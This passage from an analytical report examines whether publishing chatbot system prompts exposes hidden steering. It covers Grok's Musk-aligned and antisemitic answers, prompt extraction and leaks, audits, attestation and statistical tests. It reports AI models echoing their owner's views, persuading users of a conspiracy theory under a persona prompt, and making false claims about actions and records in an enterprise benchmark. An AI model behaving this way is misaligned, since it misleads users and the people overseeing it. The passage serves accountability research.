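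Grok 4's system prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk. Readers who trusted the published text could therefore rule out the simplest explanation, but they could not find the real one. By 15 July xAI had explained that, when asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion but that it was Grok 4, made by xAI, so it searched for what the company or its owner had said. If so, nobody at xAI chose the behaviour, and it was not steering in the strict sense. Fine-tuning that rewarded agreement with Musk might have looked the same from outside. In either case, users who did not open the search steps got answers modelled on the owner's views without knowing it.

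xAI dealt with the problem by editing the prompt. Willison (2025) found the change on GitHub, a sentence requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A second edit told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. Grok has no surname, so when users asked for one it had searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI later strengthened that edit by adding "even when asked". Publication was useful here after the event, because outsiders could see which sentences the company had added and could test whether they worked.

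If the tendency came from training, restraining it with a sentence in the prompt works only in products whose prompts include that sentence.

### The New York Times reconstruction

The July incidents left open how far the prompt changes had moved Grok's everyday political answers. The New York Times examined this in September 2025 in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, an analysis of thousands of answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters in effect recreated earlier versions of the chatbot by giving Grok, through its API, the system prompts xAI had used at different dates. Under each prompt, they asked the same 41 political questions, which came from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago.

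One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". In June Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it told a user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, a finding that several studies support. Under the prompt of 6 July, which included the "politically incorrect" instruction, Grok answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. The prompt changed the factual content of the answer as well as its tone, moving it away from the research.

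The overall pattern was less one-sided. The Times, as quoted by FlowingData, a site about statistics and graphics, reported that by 11 July answers to more than half of the 41 questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. These proportions don't show how large the shifts were, but they suggest that a few sentences of instruction give even the company that writes them only imprecise control over the answers.

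Reading successive prompts reveals more than comparing prompts from two dates. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the antisemitic posts moved Grok's answers markedly to the left, and that xAI reversed this within days. On 11 July new instructions told Grok to be more independent and not to trust secondary sources such as the mainstream media blindly. Asked how many genders there are, Grok answered "potentially infinite" on 8 July, but by 11 July it dismissed that idea and said there were two. On 15 July xAI brought back an earlier prompt that again permitted "politically incorrect" answers, ending a correction that had lasted a week.

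Some of these changes followed Musk's complaints closely. An interview with the Times reporter Kate Conger, carried by the public radio station WUSF (2025), includes the example of a user who asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Grok named misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to fix the answer by morning, and the new answer was low fertility rates, one of his long-standing concerns.

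The Times also put the questions to "Unprompted Grok", The Decoder's name for a version that businesses can use without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the prompt, not only the training, produced the slant people saw on X.

Such a study needs the exact text of each prompt and the date on which it applied. Old screenshots would not be enough, because people had asked their questions in different words and on different days, and many of Grok's replies from May had disappeared. If the model and questions stay the same and only the prompt changes, any consistent difference in the answers must come from the prompt. Asking each question many times separates that difference from random variation in the replies. The earliest prompt in The Decoder's account dates from 16 May, the day after xAI promised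 to publish. ChatGPT and Gemini have no comparable official series, and leaked copies would be a poor substitute because they have gaps and their wording is unconfirmed.

The method measures only the effect of the text on GitHub, which did not include the sentence that xAI blamed for the July posts. It also cannot show what retraining did to Grok between May and July, or how Grok behaved when it was reading live posts on X. Still, for the question it addressed, the reconstruction is the strongest result that published prompts have produced so far. It differs from the hopes of May 2025 because nobody caught a bad line in time to stop it. Reporters instead used the published record to measure the lines' effects two months later.

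### Later cases and routine readings

Later problems with Grok were discovered in other ways. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the instructions for its optional characters, including a therapist and a romantic companion. The prompt for a conspiracy-theorist character explicitly told it to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. This is milder than a hidden instruction in the main chatbot, because a person who selects such a character has some idea of what to expect. It is still an instruction to persuade people of something false, and journalists learned of it because the website exposed it.

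In January 2026 Grok was producing sexualised images of real women and children on X. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that assesses technology for families, cites a Bloomberg report of thousands of "undressed" images an hour and an investigation by California's attorney general. People discovered the problem from the images themselves. By then xAI had not updated its collection of prompts for about two months, so the prompts would have been of limited use to anyone looking for a recent change.

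Claude's prompts have had a less eventful history. Willison published his comparison of the Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 prompts two days after Opus 4.7 was released. He had Claude's coding tool load Anthropic's archive into Git, software that programmers use to track changes, so that it could show exactly which words had been added or removed.

Most of what he found concerned ordinary product decisions. The new prompt told Claude to attempt a task before asking about minor details, to keep answers short, and to let users end a conversation without urging them to stay. The last of these instructions, if anything, works against Anthropic's own interest. Anthropic had also dropped a ban on the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", presumably because the newer model no longer overused them. A new passage on eating disorders had more serious consequences for some users. If someone shows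 signs of disordered eating, Claude must not give specific numbers or plans for diet or exercise anywhere else in the conversation. Because the text is public, readers can debate whether this rule is right or too strict.

Willison highlights no instruction that harms users for Anthropic's benefit. His reading is still useful because it shows that somebody competent looks at the changes soon after release, which gives a company reason to expect exposure. But it covers only the published text. Anthropic leaves out the descriptions of 23 tools, which Willison got by asking Claude. One tool is named "recommend_claude_apps", and its description is an obvious place to check for commercial steering.

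### What these cases leave out

Outsiders cannot calculate what share of problematic instructions public reading has caught, because only the companies could supply the total number they have written. The five known cases could be out of six or out of several hundred.

The known cases are also a skewed sample. Every Grok instruction that people caught was crude. One protected the owner by name, and another made a bot talk about South Africa to baseball fans. If the furniture shop's assistant leaves out a cheaper rival, the customer sees a plausible answer about an oak table and has no reason to post about it on X. The durations are skewed in the same way, because an instruction that has gone unnoticed for two years isn't on the list. The known problems lasted from a few hours to three weeks, but that doesn't show that problems are usually corrected quickly.

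Four of the five cases involve Grok, but this does not show that xAI steers its model more than other companies do. The Grok bot answers people in public, where thousands can see a strange reply, while conversations with ChatGPT or Claude are private. Musk often announces on X that he is about to change Grok's answers, so people know when to look. He is also famous and divisive enough for any hint of favouritism to become news. xAI's relative openness also added to the count, since the company first let users extract the prompts and later published them. A company that hid its prompts better and changed them more carefully would have fewer cases on record, whatever it told its model to do.

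Anthropic's clean record could mean either that the company doesn't want to steer users against their interests or that it expects Willison to notice if it tried.

The table lists the five main cases. "Public" means the company officially published the prompt, and the last column describes the immediate correction, which did not last in two of the Grok cases.

| Case | Where the steering lay | Was the prompt public? | What first revealed it | How long it lasted | Who corrected it |
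|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini images, February 2024 | Hidden additions to users' image requests, according to outside accounts; Google blamed "tuning" | No, though Gostev had posted a way to extract it | Pictures that users posted on X | About three weeks | Google paused images of people |
| Grok and sources on Musk and Trump, February 2025 | The part of the prompt dealing with search results | No, but Grok would display it on request | A user read the line | Probably a few days at most | xAI deleted the line after complaints; by April Grok again avoided naming either man |
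| Grok and "white genocide", May 2025 | The prompt of the reply bot on X | No; xAI began publishing afterwards | Off-topic replies | Several hours | xAI restored the earlier prompt |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | The prompt, including wording absent from GitHub by xAI's account | Partly | Users noticed a rightward tilt and outsiders read the new lines; the antisemitic posts followed | About two days for the public line | xAI removed the line, then permitted "politically incorrect" answers again on 15 July |
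| Grok 4's searches for Musk, July 2025 | Unclear; xAI says the model inferred that it should match the company | Yes, with no such instruction in it | Searches visible in Grok's displayed reasoning | Less than a week | xAI added a corrective line |

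## Is the published text what the model actually receives?

xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 partly on a sentence that was missing from its published prompts. There are two ways such a mismatch can arise. A company may publish only part of the text its model receives, or it may change the live prompt and leave an old version on display. Neither requires an intention to deceive.

### What the published prompts leave out

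The largest known omission from Claude's published prompts is the tool descriptions, which contain policy as well as technical detail. In the leaked copy that Willison read in May 2025, the search instructions told Claude when to answer from its own knowledge and how many searches to run for a complex question, and prohibited it from reproducing song lyrics in any form.

The official archive alone would probably give readers the wrong history of that last rule. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, found a long new section against reproducing lyrics in the published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 and suspected a link with a lawsuit by two music publishers that had become public days earlier. The archive therefore suggests that Anthropic imposed the rule after the publishers sued, but the leaked copy shows that Claude's search instructions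 had contained a similar rule more than fifteen months before.

Some published prompts are templates, with blanks that the company's software fills in when a conversation begins. Claude's has a blank for the current date and time. The Grok template that xAI released in May 2025, part of which the AI Futures Project reproduced, also has passages that the model receives only when search or memory is on. If a company adds unpublished text at run time, the model's answers can change while the published file stays the same.

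Companies can also move an instruction from the published part of a prompt to an unpublished part. Under Anthropic's prompt for Claude Fable 5, the model had to give an abusive user one warning before ending the conversation. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 doesn't mention the tool for ending conversations, so a reader comparing the two might think Anthropic had dropped the rule. But when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool, its answer described a fuller procedure, in which the model tries several times to redirect the user, then gives a warning, then ends the chat. According to that answer, these rules are in a separate block after the core prompt, one of several that depend on which features are on. Models can be wrong about their own instructions, but this answer fits the tool descriptions Willison had extracted earlier.

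Anthropic may insert further text partway through a conversation. The prompt it published for Opus 4.7 in April 2026 lists six reminders that Anthropic might send, for example when a classifier (an automatic filter) flags the user's message. One concerns ethics, another concerns intellectual property, and a third, which Anthropic adds to the end of the user's message, helps Claude remember its instructions in long conversations. Anthropic promises in the prompt that no reminder will loosen Claude's restrictions or ask it to act against its values, but outsiders can't check this because the prompt doesn't include the reminders' wording.

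Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), a page from the Spanish version of its archive, marks the long-conversation reminder as added on 18 January 2026. The published prompt began to mention the reminder on that date, but Anthropic may have used it earlier.

The date that OpenAI gives GPT-5 through the API seems to be part of a longer hidden text. *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a version that another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted, in which the default length of answers is set at 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison could not confirm the extraction directly, but GPT-5 also gave a figure of about 3 when he asked it about the setting. A business that builds on GPT-5 may therefore get brief answers without asking for them, although the extracted text tells the model to defer to the developer's wishes about length.

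Anthropic's published prompts don't apply to the API. In tests, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the claude.ai prompt than through the API without a system prompt. Someone who reads the published prompt and then uses Claude inside another company's product may have less protection than the text suggests.

Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code or for Cowork, its tool for office tasks. However, Claude Code runs on the user's computer, so outsiders can extract its prompts from the software. Piebald AI's *claude code system prompts* uses a script to collect them from each release. The text is exactly what the program contains, apart from blanks for details such as the names of available tools. In this respect the unofficial copy is better evidence than an official web page, because it comes from the software that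 people run, though it would miss anything that Anthropic's servers added afterwards. ChatGPT's prompt stays on OpenAI's servers, so nobody outside can inspect it this way.

Businesses that build on someone else's model add the last layer of instructions. GitHub's Spark, which turns a written description into a working app, has a long prompt that Willison had to reverse-engineer from the product. Neumann and colleagues call these layers a "prompt stack" and point out that the parties writing them can't fully see each other's instructions.

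### Why published copies go out of date

When a company updates its public copy by hand, someone has to remember to change it after changing the live prompt. Users notice a failed change to the live prompt because the product misbehaves, but a failure to update the copy doesn't affect the product, so it can go uncorrected for months.

The published text is likely to differ most from the live prompt just after something has gone wrong, when readers most need it. Neumann and colleagues note that companies often edit prompts as quick fixes at such times, and engineers dealing with a public scandal have more urgent work than updating the copy on GitHub.

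Willison urged xAI in July 2025 to make its GitHub collection update automatically whenever new prompts went live. The simplest way is for the live service and the public page to use the same file, so that releasing a new prompt also publishes it. Staff then have no second step to forget, and each version gets an accurate date. An employee who bypassed the normal release system might still be able to change the prompt without publishing the change.

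Automatic publication keeps the public copy of a system prompt up to date, but it doesn't ensure that the copy is complete. If the tool descriptions and reminders are in other files, the public won't see them unless the company publishes those files too.

Anthropic still maintains its archive. Its Indonesian-language page *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has an entry dated 9 November 2026 that lists Claude Fable 5.2 among the latest models. Outsiders can also partly protect the record. Willison runs software that checks Anthropic's pages daily and records changes, so if the company rewrote an old entry, his collection should still have the earlier wording. The software can't access the live prompt, so it can't show whether the newest entry is the one in use.

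### Legal penalties and whistleblowers

The AI Futures Project relies on corporate law and whistleblowers to ensure that published prompts match what models actually receive. It cites a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley as an example of the protection employees would need, and it imagines a reward for those who come forward.

Under such laws, an employee can explain why the company added an instruction, which no technical check can do. The laws also cost little when nobody lies. But companies are liable for false statements, and a company can publish very little without making one. Anthropic, for example, acknowledges that it has unpublished versions, so leaving them out doesn't make its pages false. A legal duty would have to specify which text companies must disclose, as the Lummis bill does.

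A company might also escape a fraud claim if its published prompt went out of date because nobody updated it, since fraud generally requires knowledge or recklessness. The risk of a whistleblower depends on how many people know what the real prompt says. Dozens of staff may work on a major chatbot's prompt, but the owner of the furniture shop may have written the shop's prompt alone.

### Giving an auditor the assembled prompt

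An outside auditor could compare the published text with what the model received. The most direct method would be to hold conversations from ordinary accounts at times the company can't predict, then require the company to hand over the complete input for each one, with the blanks filled in and any reminders included. This would expose no other user's messages, because the conversations are the auditor's own.

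An audit like this is more likely to find unpublished text when that text is common. If 1% of conversations contain an extra instruction, an auditor who checks 300 conversations at random has about a 95% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If the instruction appears in only one conversation in 10,000, the chance falls to about 3%. An auditor looking for rare instructions would need to choose conversations on subjects where a company has a motive to steer the model's answers, such as its competitors or its owner.

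Auditors can also help with text that a company has good reason to withhold. The AI Futures Project has proposed that outside experts vouch for redacted passages, and this would work equally well for tool descriptions. But the public would have to trust the auditor, who would have to trust that the company's records are genuine.

### Signed logs, attestation and cryptographic proof

Cryptographic methods aim to reduce that dependence on trust. They use hashes, which are short codes computed from a text. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different code, so comparing hashes can show whether two texts are the same.

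A company could sign each version of its prompt and enter it in a public log that allows additions but no deletions. Such logs usually combine the hashes of all their entries into a single code, so altering an old entry changes the code. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) notes that a log's operator might still show different histories to different people, and that detecting this requires readers who compare what they see, or independent witnesses. Something outside the log must also ensure that every relevant event gets recorded. A signed log can prove that a company committed to a certain text by a certain date and has not altered it since, but not that the model received that text.

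Hardware attestation addresses this second point. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, worked out a design for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency wants to keep its scoring rules from applicants, who might write to please the model, but also wants to prove that it applied the rules it had approved. The design works as follows:

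1. The agency enters hashes of the approved model, scoring rules, prompt template and software in a public log.
2. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter.
3. When the environment starts, the processor computes hashes of what it has loaded and signs them with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
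4. For each application, the environment hashes the full input, including the system prompt, and the model's answer, and signs a record of both.
5. An auditor checks the signatures and compares the hashes from the processor with those in the log.

The fourth step would be the most useful for finding unpublished instructions if it were applied to a chatbot. An auditor could assemble the input from the published prompt and the conversation, compute its hash, and compare it with the signed one. The hashes would differ if the company had added a reminder, but also if a date were missing or there were an extra space. The company would therefore also have to disclose how it fills the blanks and joins the pieces.

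Bicakci's paper reports no trial of its design, but parts of the design exist. According to Bicakci, Microsoft's Azure cloud runs a model in such an environment, with a publicly verifiable policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, software and system prompt.

Bicakci notes that attestation can show that the approved model ran with the approved instructions, but not that the instructions were fair or that training had not biased the model. It also depends on the chip manufacturer's keys and on the hardware having no undiscovered flaws. The agency would have a conflict of interest if it kept its own list of approved hashes, so Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep it. The same problem would arise with a chatbot if a company approved a prompt that favoured its own products and published only the hash. Attestation would confirm that the model received the prompt, but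 the public wouldn't know what it contained.

Instead of relying on trusted hardware, a company can supply a cryptographic proof, which shows mathematically that a particular answer came from a particular computation, without revealing the model. *Sable* (2026) compares this with trusted hardware, repeating the computation elsewhere, and statistical fingerprints. Of these methods, only the cryptographic proof relies solely on cryptographic assumptions and lets anyone check it later without the model's weights. The drawback is how long the proof takes to produce. A chatbot has to answer in seconds, but *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for rented models, reports that one system takes up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters.

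Researchers are trying to make such proofs practical for commercial services, but they don't share the goal of making prompts public. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to let any customer verify what ran behind an API, but requires system prompts and tool templates to stay hidden. A customer could learn that the provider had not swapped in a cheaper model or prompt, but would still need the prompt's text to know what instructions the model received.

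### Testing answers from outside

All these methods need the company's cooperation, but statistical tests may not, because they use only answers that any customer can get. Levin and colleagues designed the best-known of these tests, published in *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (2025), to help companies find out whether a competitor had copied a proprietary prompt. The same test can check whether a service uses the prompt it has published. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) explains how the test works and applies it to ideological steering.

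For the furniture shop, the test would go like this (the numbers are illustrative):

1. Write 20 questions and put each to the shop's live assistant 10 times. Language models vary their wording, so one answer to each is not enough.
2. Run the same model with the shop's published prompt, and put the same questions to it 10 times each.
3. Use a separate program to turn every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
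4. Average the numbers for each set of 200 answers, and calculate how similar the two averages are.
5. For each question, mix the live answers with the reference answers, deal them at random into two new groups, and calculate the similarity again. Repeat this 1,000 times.
6. Count how often the random groups were as different as the real ones.

The shuffling in the fifth step shows how much difference to expect by chance. If both sets of answers came from the same prompt, the real groups should differ about as much as the shuffled ones. If only 3 of the 1,000 shuffles produce groups at least as different as the real ones, the probability of getting such a large difference by chance is about 0.003, and the tester concludes that the prompts differ. If 400 do, the tester has no evidence of a difference. The prompts could still differ, because a hidden instruction may concern a subject that the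 questions didn't cover.

Kröger and Barkett added religious or political leanings to short prompts and tested three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. The test classified between 95% and 100% of the pairs correctly. It worked even when the prompt gave the model a belief in a conspiracy theory and told it not to mention that belief, and the questions were about politics in general. They then wrote a version of Grok 4's published prompt with a conservative Christian outlook, and the test was right in all 50 comparisons.

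These results are encouraging but come from easy conditions. Kröger and Barkett supplied both prompts and assumed the model stayed the same, so they did not test a live chat product against its published text. Each biased prompt also gave the model a whole outlook, which probably affects many answers. The shop's instruction not to name competitors would change only answers where a competitor might have come up, and the other answers would make the difference harder to detect.

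The test is also too sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Kröger and Barkett report that even typing errors can produce a detectable shift. With their 5% threshold, testing an unchanged service daily would also produce about 18 false alarms a year unless the tester applied a stricter standard.

### When outsiders cannot run the same model

The second step of the test requires the same model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so outsiders could test a hosted DeepSeek service if the company published its prompt. ChatGPT, Claude and most other leading chatbots run on models that their makers keep private. A related test compares a service's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. *From Models to Services* reports that this test had a median power of 77.4% with about ten samples per prompt, meaning it would catch a typical distortion about three times in four. Outsiders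 have no trusted copy of a closed model, so a statistical audit can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones.

An outsider might test a published prompt by adding it to requests through the company's API and comparing the answers with those from the app. With Claude, the answers would probably differ even if Anthropic had published its core prompt accurately, because the app also supplies tool descriptions and other blocks of text. With GPT-5, the API adds its own text. A difference in answers therefore wouldn't show that the published prompt was inaccurate.

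*CertClaim* (2026) addresses a similar problem in coding tools. A provider may legitimately add a system prompt, switch the reasoning mode or serve a lower-precision copy of a model, and a test against one fixed reference would flag each change as fraud. CertClaim therefore includes the permitted configurations in the provider's claim and tests whether any of them explains the answers. If a company published all its prompt versions, with the conditions for each, outsiders could test a chatbot in much the same way. Publishing one version, as Anthropic does, doesn't give them enough information to do this.

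Outsiders can still monitor a closed service for changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) presents a method that uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. It can detect a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning by sending one token and requesting one back, but only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned those probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that doesn't need them. It searches for inputs whose answers shift sharply after tiny changes to the model, and it costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that relies on answers alone.

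Monitoring of this kind would make a dated archive more useful. If a service's answers changed on Tuesday and the company published no new prompt, journalists would know which date to ask about. They wouldn't know the cause, which could be new hardware, a retrained model or an edited prompt. Both methods also monitor APIs, but Anthropic publishes prompts only for its apps, where the same checks would be harder to automate.

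## Can a reader tell from a prompt how the model will behave?

Even if a company publishes the exact text that its model receives, outsiders can use it to catch steering only if the text reveals what the company intends and lets them predict what the model will do. In *Prompt Governance?*, a review of research and policy, Neumann and colleagues found that government policies on system prompts rest on both assumptions and concluded that neither reliably holds.

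The intent behind a prompt is hard to infer because one sentence can serve several purposes, as with the leaked rule against Claude admitting copyright infringement. Software also generates some prompts, including ones that a paper in the review describes as "remarkably different from anything a human practitioner would be likely to generate".

*From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the behaviour that a model's creators intend from the behaviour it shows in use. It notes that system prompts look more like statements of a position than any other part of a model does, but that the model's answers do not always reflect that position.

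### What 287 papers claim about system prompts

For the review, Neumann and colleagues searched the Scopus database for work from 2022 to 2025 on system-level instructions and found 923 records. They screened 746 abstracts, read 373 papers in full, and kept the 287 that made a distinct claim about the purpose or effect of such instructions. They grouped the claims under eight goals and found that, for every goal, some claims described system prompts as helping and others as hindering.

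| Goal | Claims that system prompts help | Claims that they fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with people's values | Stating values explicitly can reduce unsafe answers | Models follow built-in values such as helpfulness more reliably than values that users define |
| Accessible control | Developers can change behaviour at once by editing text | Behaviour is hard to predict even when the text is readable |
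| Adapting to a field or role | Prompts can set roles and encode an organisation's policies | Models don't enforce all rules equally, and roles may barely affect content |
| Performance | Well-designed prompts raise accuracy | Some studies find no measurable effect |
| Stability | Ranking instructions keeps behaviour consistent | Adding or reordering instructions makes answers less stable |
| Security | Defensive prompts block many attacks | A system prompt can itself be the means of attack |
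| Writing and maintaining prompts | Repeated trial and revision produces good prompts | Automatically generated prompts may drift from the intended meaning |
| Auditing | Good documentation lets auditors trace a prompt across decisions | Effects vary with the model and with small changes in phrasing, so findings may not transfer |

The review lists claims without assessing the experiments behind them. Two papers that contradict each other may both be right, because their experiments used different models and tasks. That would not make the second assumption sound, because someone reading a prompt would need to know which findings apply to that particular model and product, and usually doesn't.

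Neumann and colleagues warn that regulators who rely on prompt text may get a "false sense of control", believing they have dealt with a risk when they have only addressed the prompt's wording. In one form of this, which they call a compliance illusion, a prompt appears to meet a requirement but the model's behaviour does not.

Suppose a regulator required shopping assistants to be impartial. The furniture shop could add "Give customers impartial advice" to the end of its prompt, keep the earlier line about not naming other shops, and publish the new version. An inspector who checked the prompt for an impartiality instruction would find one, but customers might get the same answers as before.

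### The same information in two places

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers shows how a harmless-looking sentence can affect answers. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with 50 descriptions of the user, covering ethnicity, politics, religion, trade union membership, health, sex and sexual orientation. The description appeared in the system prompt in one condition (for example, that the model was talking to a Christian) and in the user's message in another ("I am a Christian"). Two more conditions only hinted at the user's identity through tastes, habits and values, and a fifth gave no information about identity.

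The models then wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for each audience. A separate program scored how negative each description was. For each described group, the researchers took the gap between the highest and lowest scores across audiences, then averaged these gaps. A large average means the model's portrayal of a group depends heavily on who is asking.

When the identity was explicit, the average gap was larger in five of the six models if the identity appeared in the system prompt rather than the user's message. The difference was 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.227 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.127 for GPT-4o and 0.062 for the smallest Gemini model. GPT-4o-mini showed almost no difference (−0.003). When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo that perpetuates economic inequality".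 When the user's message gave the same identity, the model described centrists neutrally, as people who take ideas from both left and right.

In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as allocating organ transplants or financial help. The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. In one transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, B, C, D when the user's message identified the user as Black, but A, C, B, D when the system prompt did. The rankings agree on five of the six pairs of cases, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. In the system-prompt version, the model also imitated Black American speech in its answer.

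When identities were stated explicitly, five of the six models moved further from their no-information rankings if the identity was in the system prompt, though the two placements produced shifts of similar size overall. Someone who read "You are talking to a Christian" in a published prompt might expect a change of tone or a few religious references, but would have little reason to expect a change in who the model ranks second for a transplant.

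The system prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", but the user's message did not, so some of the difference may come from this extra instruction rather than the placement. The comparison is also limited to models from 2024.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, avoided this flaw by keeping the wording identical and changing only how it reached the model. They tested 14 open-weight models on conflicting instructions, such as two different formats for the same field name. Placement mattered, but the system prompt was not always the stronger position. In tasks where the model had to call a tool or write a file, a policy in the system message prevailed 6 to 49 percentage points less often than the same text labelled as a policy in a user message.

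### How reliably models follow their prompts

The best recent models usually obey a single clear rule. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, five times each, on user requests that challenged a rule in the system prompt. On average, the models followed the rule in 84.6% of cases. GPT 5.4 scored 98.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 93.1% and the open-weight Qwen 3 235B 60.4%. The researchers work for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security.

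The model followed rules about permitted topics and opinions most often, in 93.8% of cases. These rules include bans on mentioning competitors, so the furniture shop's instruction not to name other shops would probably work. The model followed rules about which tools it could use in only 71% of cases, and a ban on using any tool in 53%.

Wording also made a large difference. Adding clauses such as an order to ignore attempts to override the rule raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%, though a lay reader would probably take the two versions to mean the same thing. When the prompt also prescribed the exact refusal, the average fell to 85%, partly because the model then had to meet two requirements to pass.

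It is harder to predict a model's behavior from a prompt whose instructions conflict. When Laddha and colleagues put two incompatible instructions in the system message, only 11% to 36% of the answers that followed either one followed the second. If the furniture shop's model behaved the same way, it would usually follow the older sales instruction instead of the new sentence about impartial advice. Users would rarely find out, because at most 2.9% of answers to conflicting pairs mentioned the conflict or hedged about it, by the researchers' keyword count.

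Behavior is harder to predict when a prompt contains conflicting roles. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposed roles in one system prompt, with no rule about which took priority. The models acknowledged a conflict 72% of the time when asked directly whether the roles were compatible, but stated it openly only 22% of the time when answering an ordinary question. When the roles were buyer and seller, the buyer's side dominated 48% of answers and the seller's side 14%. Reversing the order of the roles had little effect. Someone who read both roles in a shop's prompt could easily expect the seller's side to dominate instead.

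Long prompts also make a model's behavior harder to predict, because models that follow most instructions individually often fail to follow all of them together. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on up to twelve requirements at a time, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. Given eight requirements, the models met each one about 41% of the time but all eight only 5.7% of the time. The share of fully correct answers fell below half at seven requirements for GPT-5.5, the strongest model, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15.

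These requirements are artificial, and Vasileva did not put them in system prompts. In a real prompt, most lines don't apply to most questions. But failures in the experiment were nearly independent, so even small failure rates would add up. If 40 lines did apply to an answer and the model followed each 98% of the time, it would follow all 40 in only about 45% of answers (0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45). The rate for a single line is enough for a reader worried about that line, but a regulator who wants the whole prompt obeyed needs the much lower rate for all of them together.

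*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations of four to ten turns, with up to three formatting requirements spread over the turns. It kept only tasks that a strong model had solved at least once in eight attempts, yet the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every requirement in only 48.4% of them. The number of requirements caused most of the difficulty, and the length of the conversation made no detectable difference. Length may matter in longer conversations, since the paper cites a 50-turn benchmark in which accuracy fell as the conversation went on.

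Prompts are not a dependable guide to how newer models behave either. For *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on office tasks in a simulated company, using software that their own firm sells. Three of the four best models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, each committed a violation in 22% to 24% of runs. In most tasks, the prompt included an instruction to answer only from data the model had read, but false claims about actions or records were still the most common violation across all the models.

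In one task, the official record listed a support ticket as solved, but the researchers had planted chat messages saying it had been reopened. Given the same instructions, two models from the same company gave different answers: Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported the ticket as open in all three runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. A published prompt therefore has limited use for predicting behaviour unless readers also know which model receives it.

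### Two predictions and a test

*Prompt Governance?* quotes the instruction "Avoid generating content involving real public figures" and gives the example of a student who asks for a homework essay about Taylor Swift. Different readers might expect the model to respond differently.

A lay reader would probably predict a refusal, since Swift is a real public figure and an essay counts as content. The reader might also assume the rule treats all public figures alike. Two studies from the MIT Media Lab suggest such predictions deserve caution. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), participants wrote a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot and predicted traits such as empathy and flattery. They misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse.

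*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a follow-up with 246 people, found that participants anticipated and judged a chatbot's behaviour better when they could see a display of the model's internal state. The display also reduced their overconfidence. Both studies used small Llama models and measured traits from the models' internal activity rather than their answers, so some of the participants' "errors" might have been fair descriptions of what the chatbots wrote.

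A specialist would make a less definite prediction, because "avoid" is weaker than "never", the surrounding text might limit the rule to fiction, and the model's training also pushes it to help with homework. The specialist might expect the model to write a factual essay about Swift but refuse a satirical story about a senator, and would want to know which model it was and what else the prompt contained. This prediction is better but still a guess. According to the review, people who write prompts often rely on trial and error themselves.

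A tester can measure the effect of a particular line, rather than guess it, by sending the same requests with and without that line while keeping the model and the rest of the prompt the same. This differs from the previous section's test of whether a service uses its published prompt.

For the rule about public figures, a tester could write 20 requests of each of three kinds and send each request ten times with the line and ten times without it. Each percentage below would then come from 200 answers (the results are invented):

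| Request | Refused without the line | Refused with the line |
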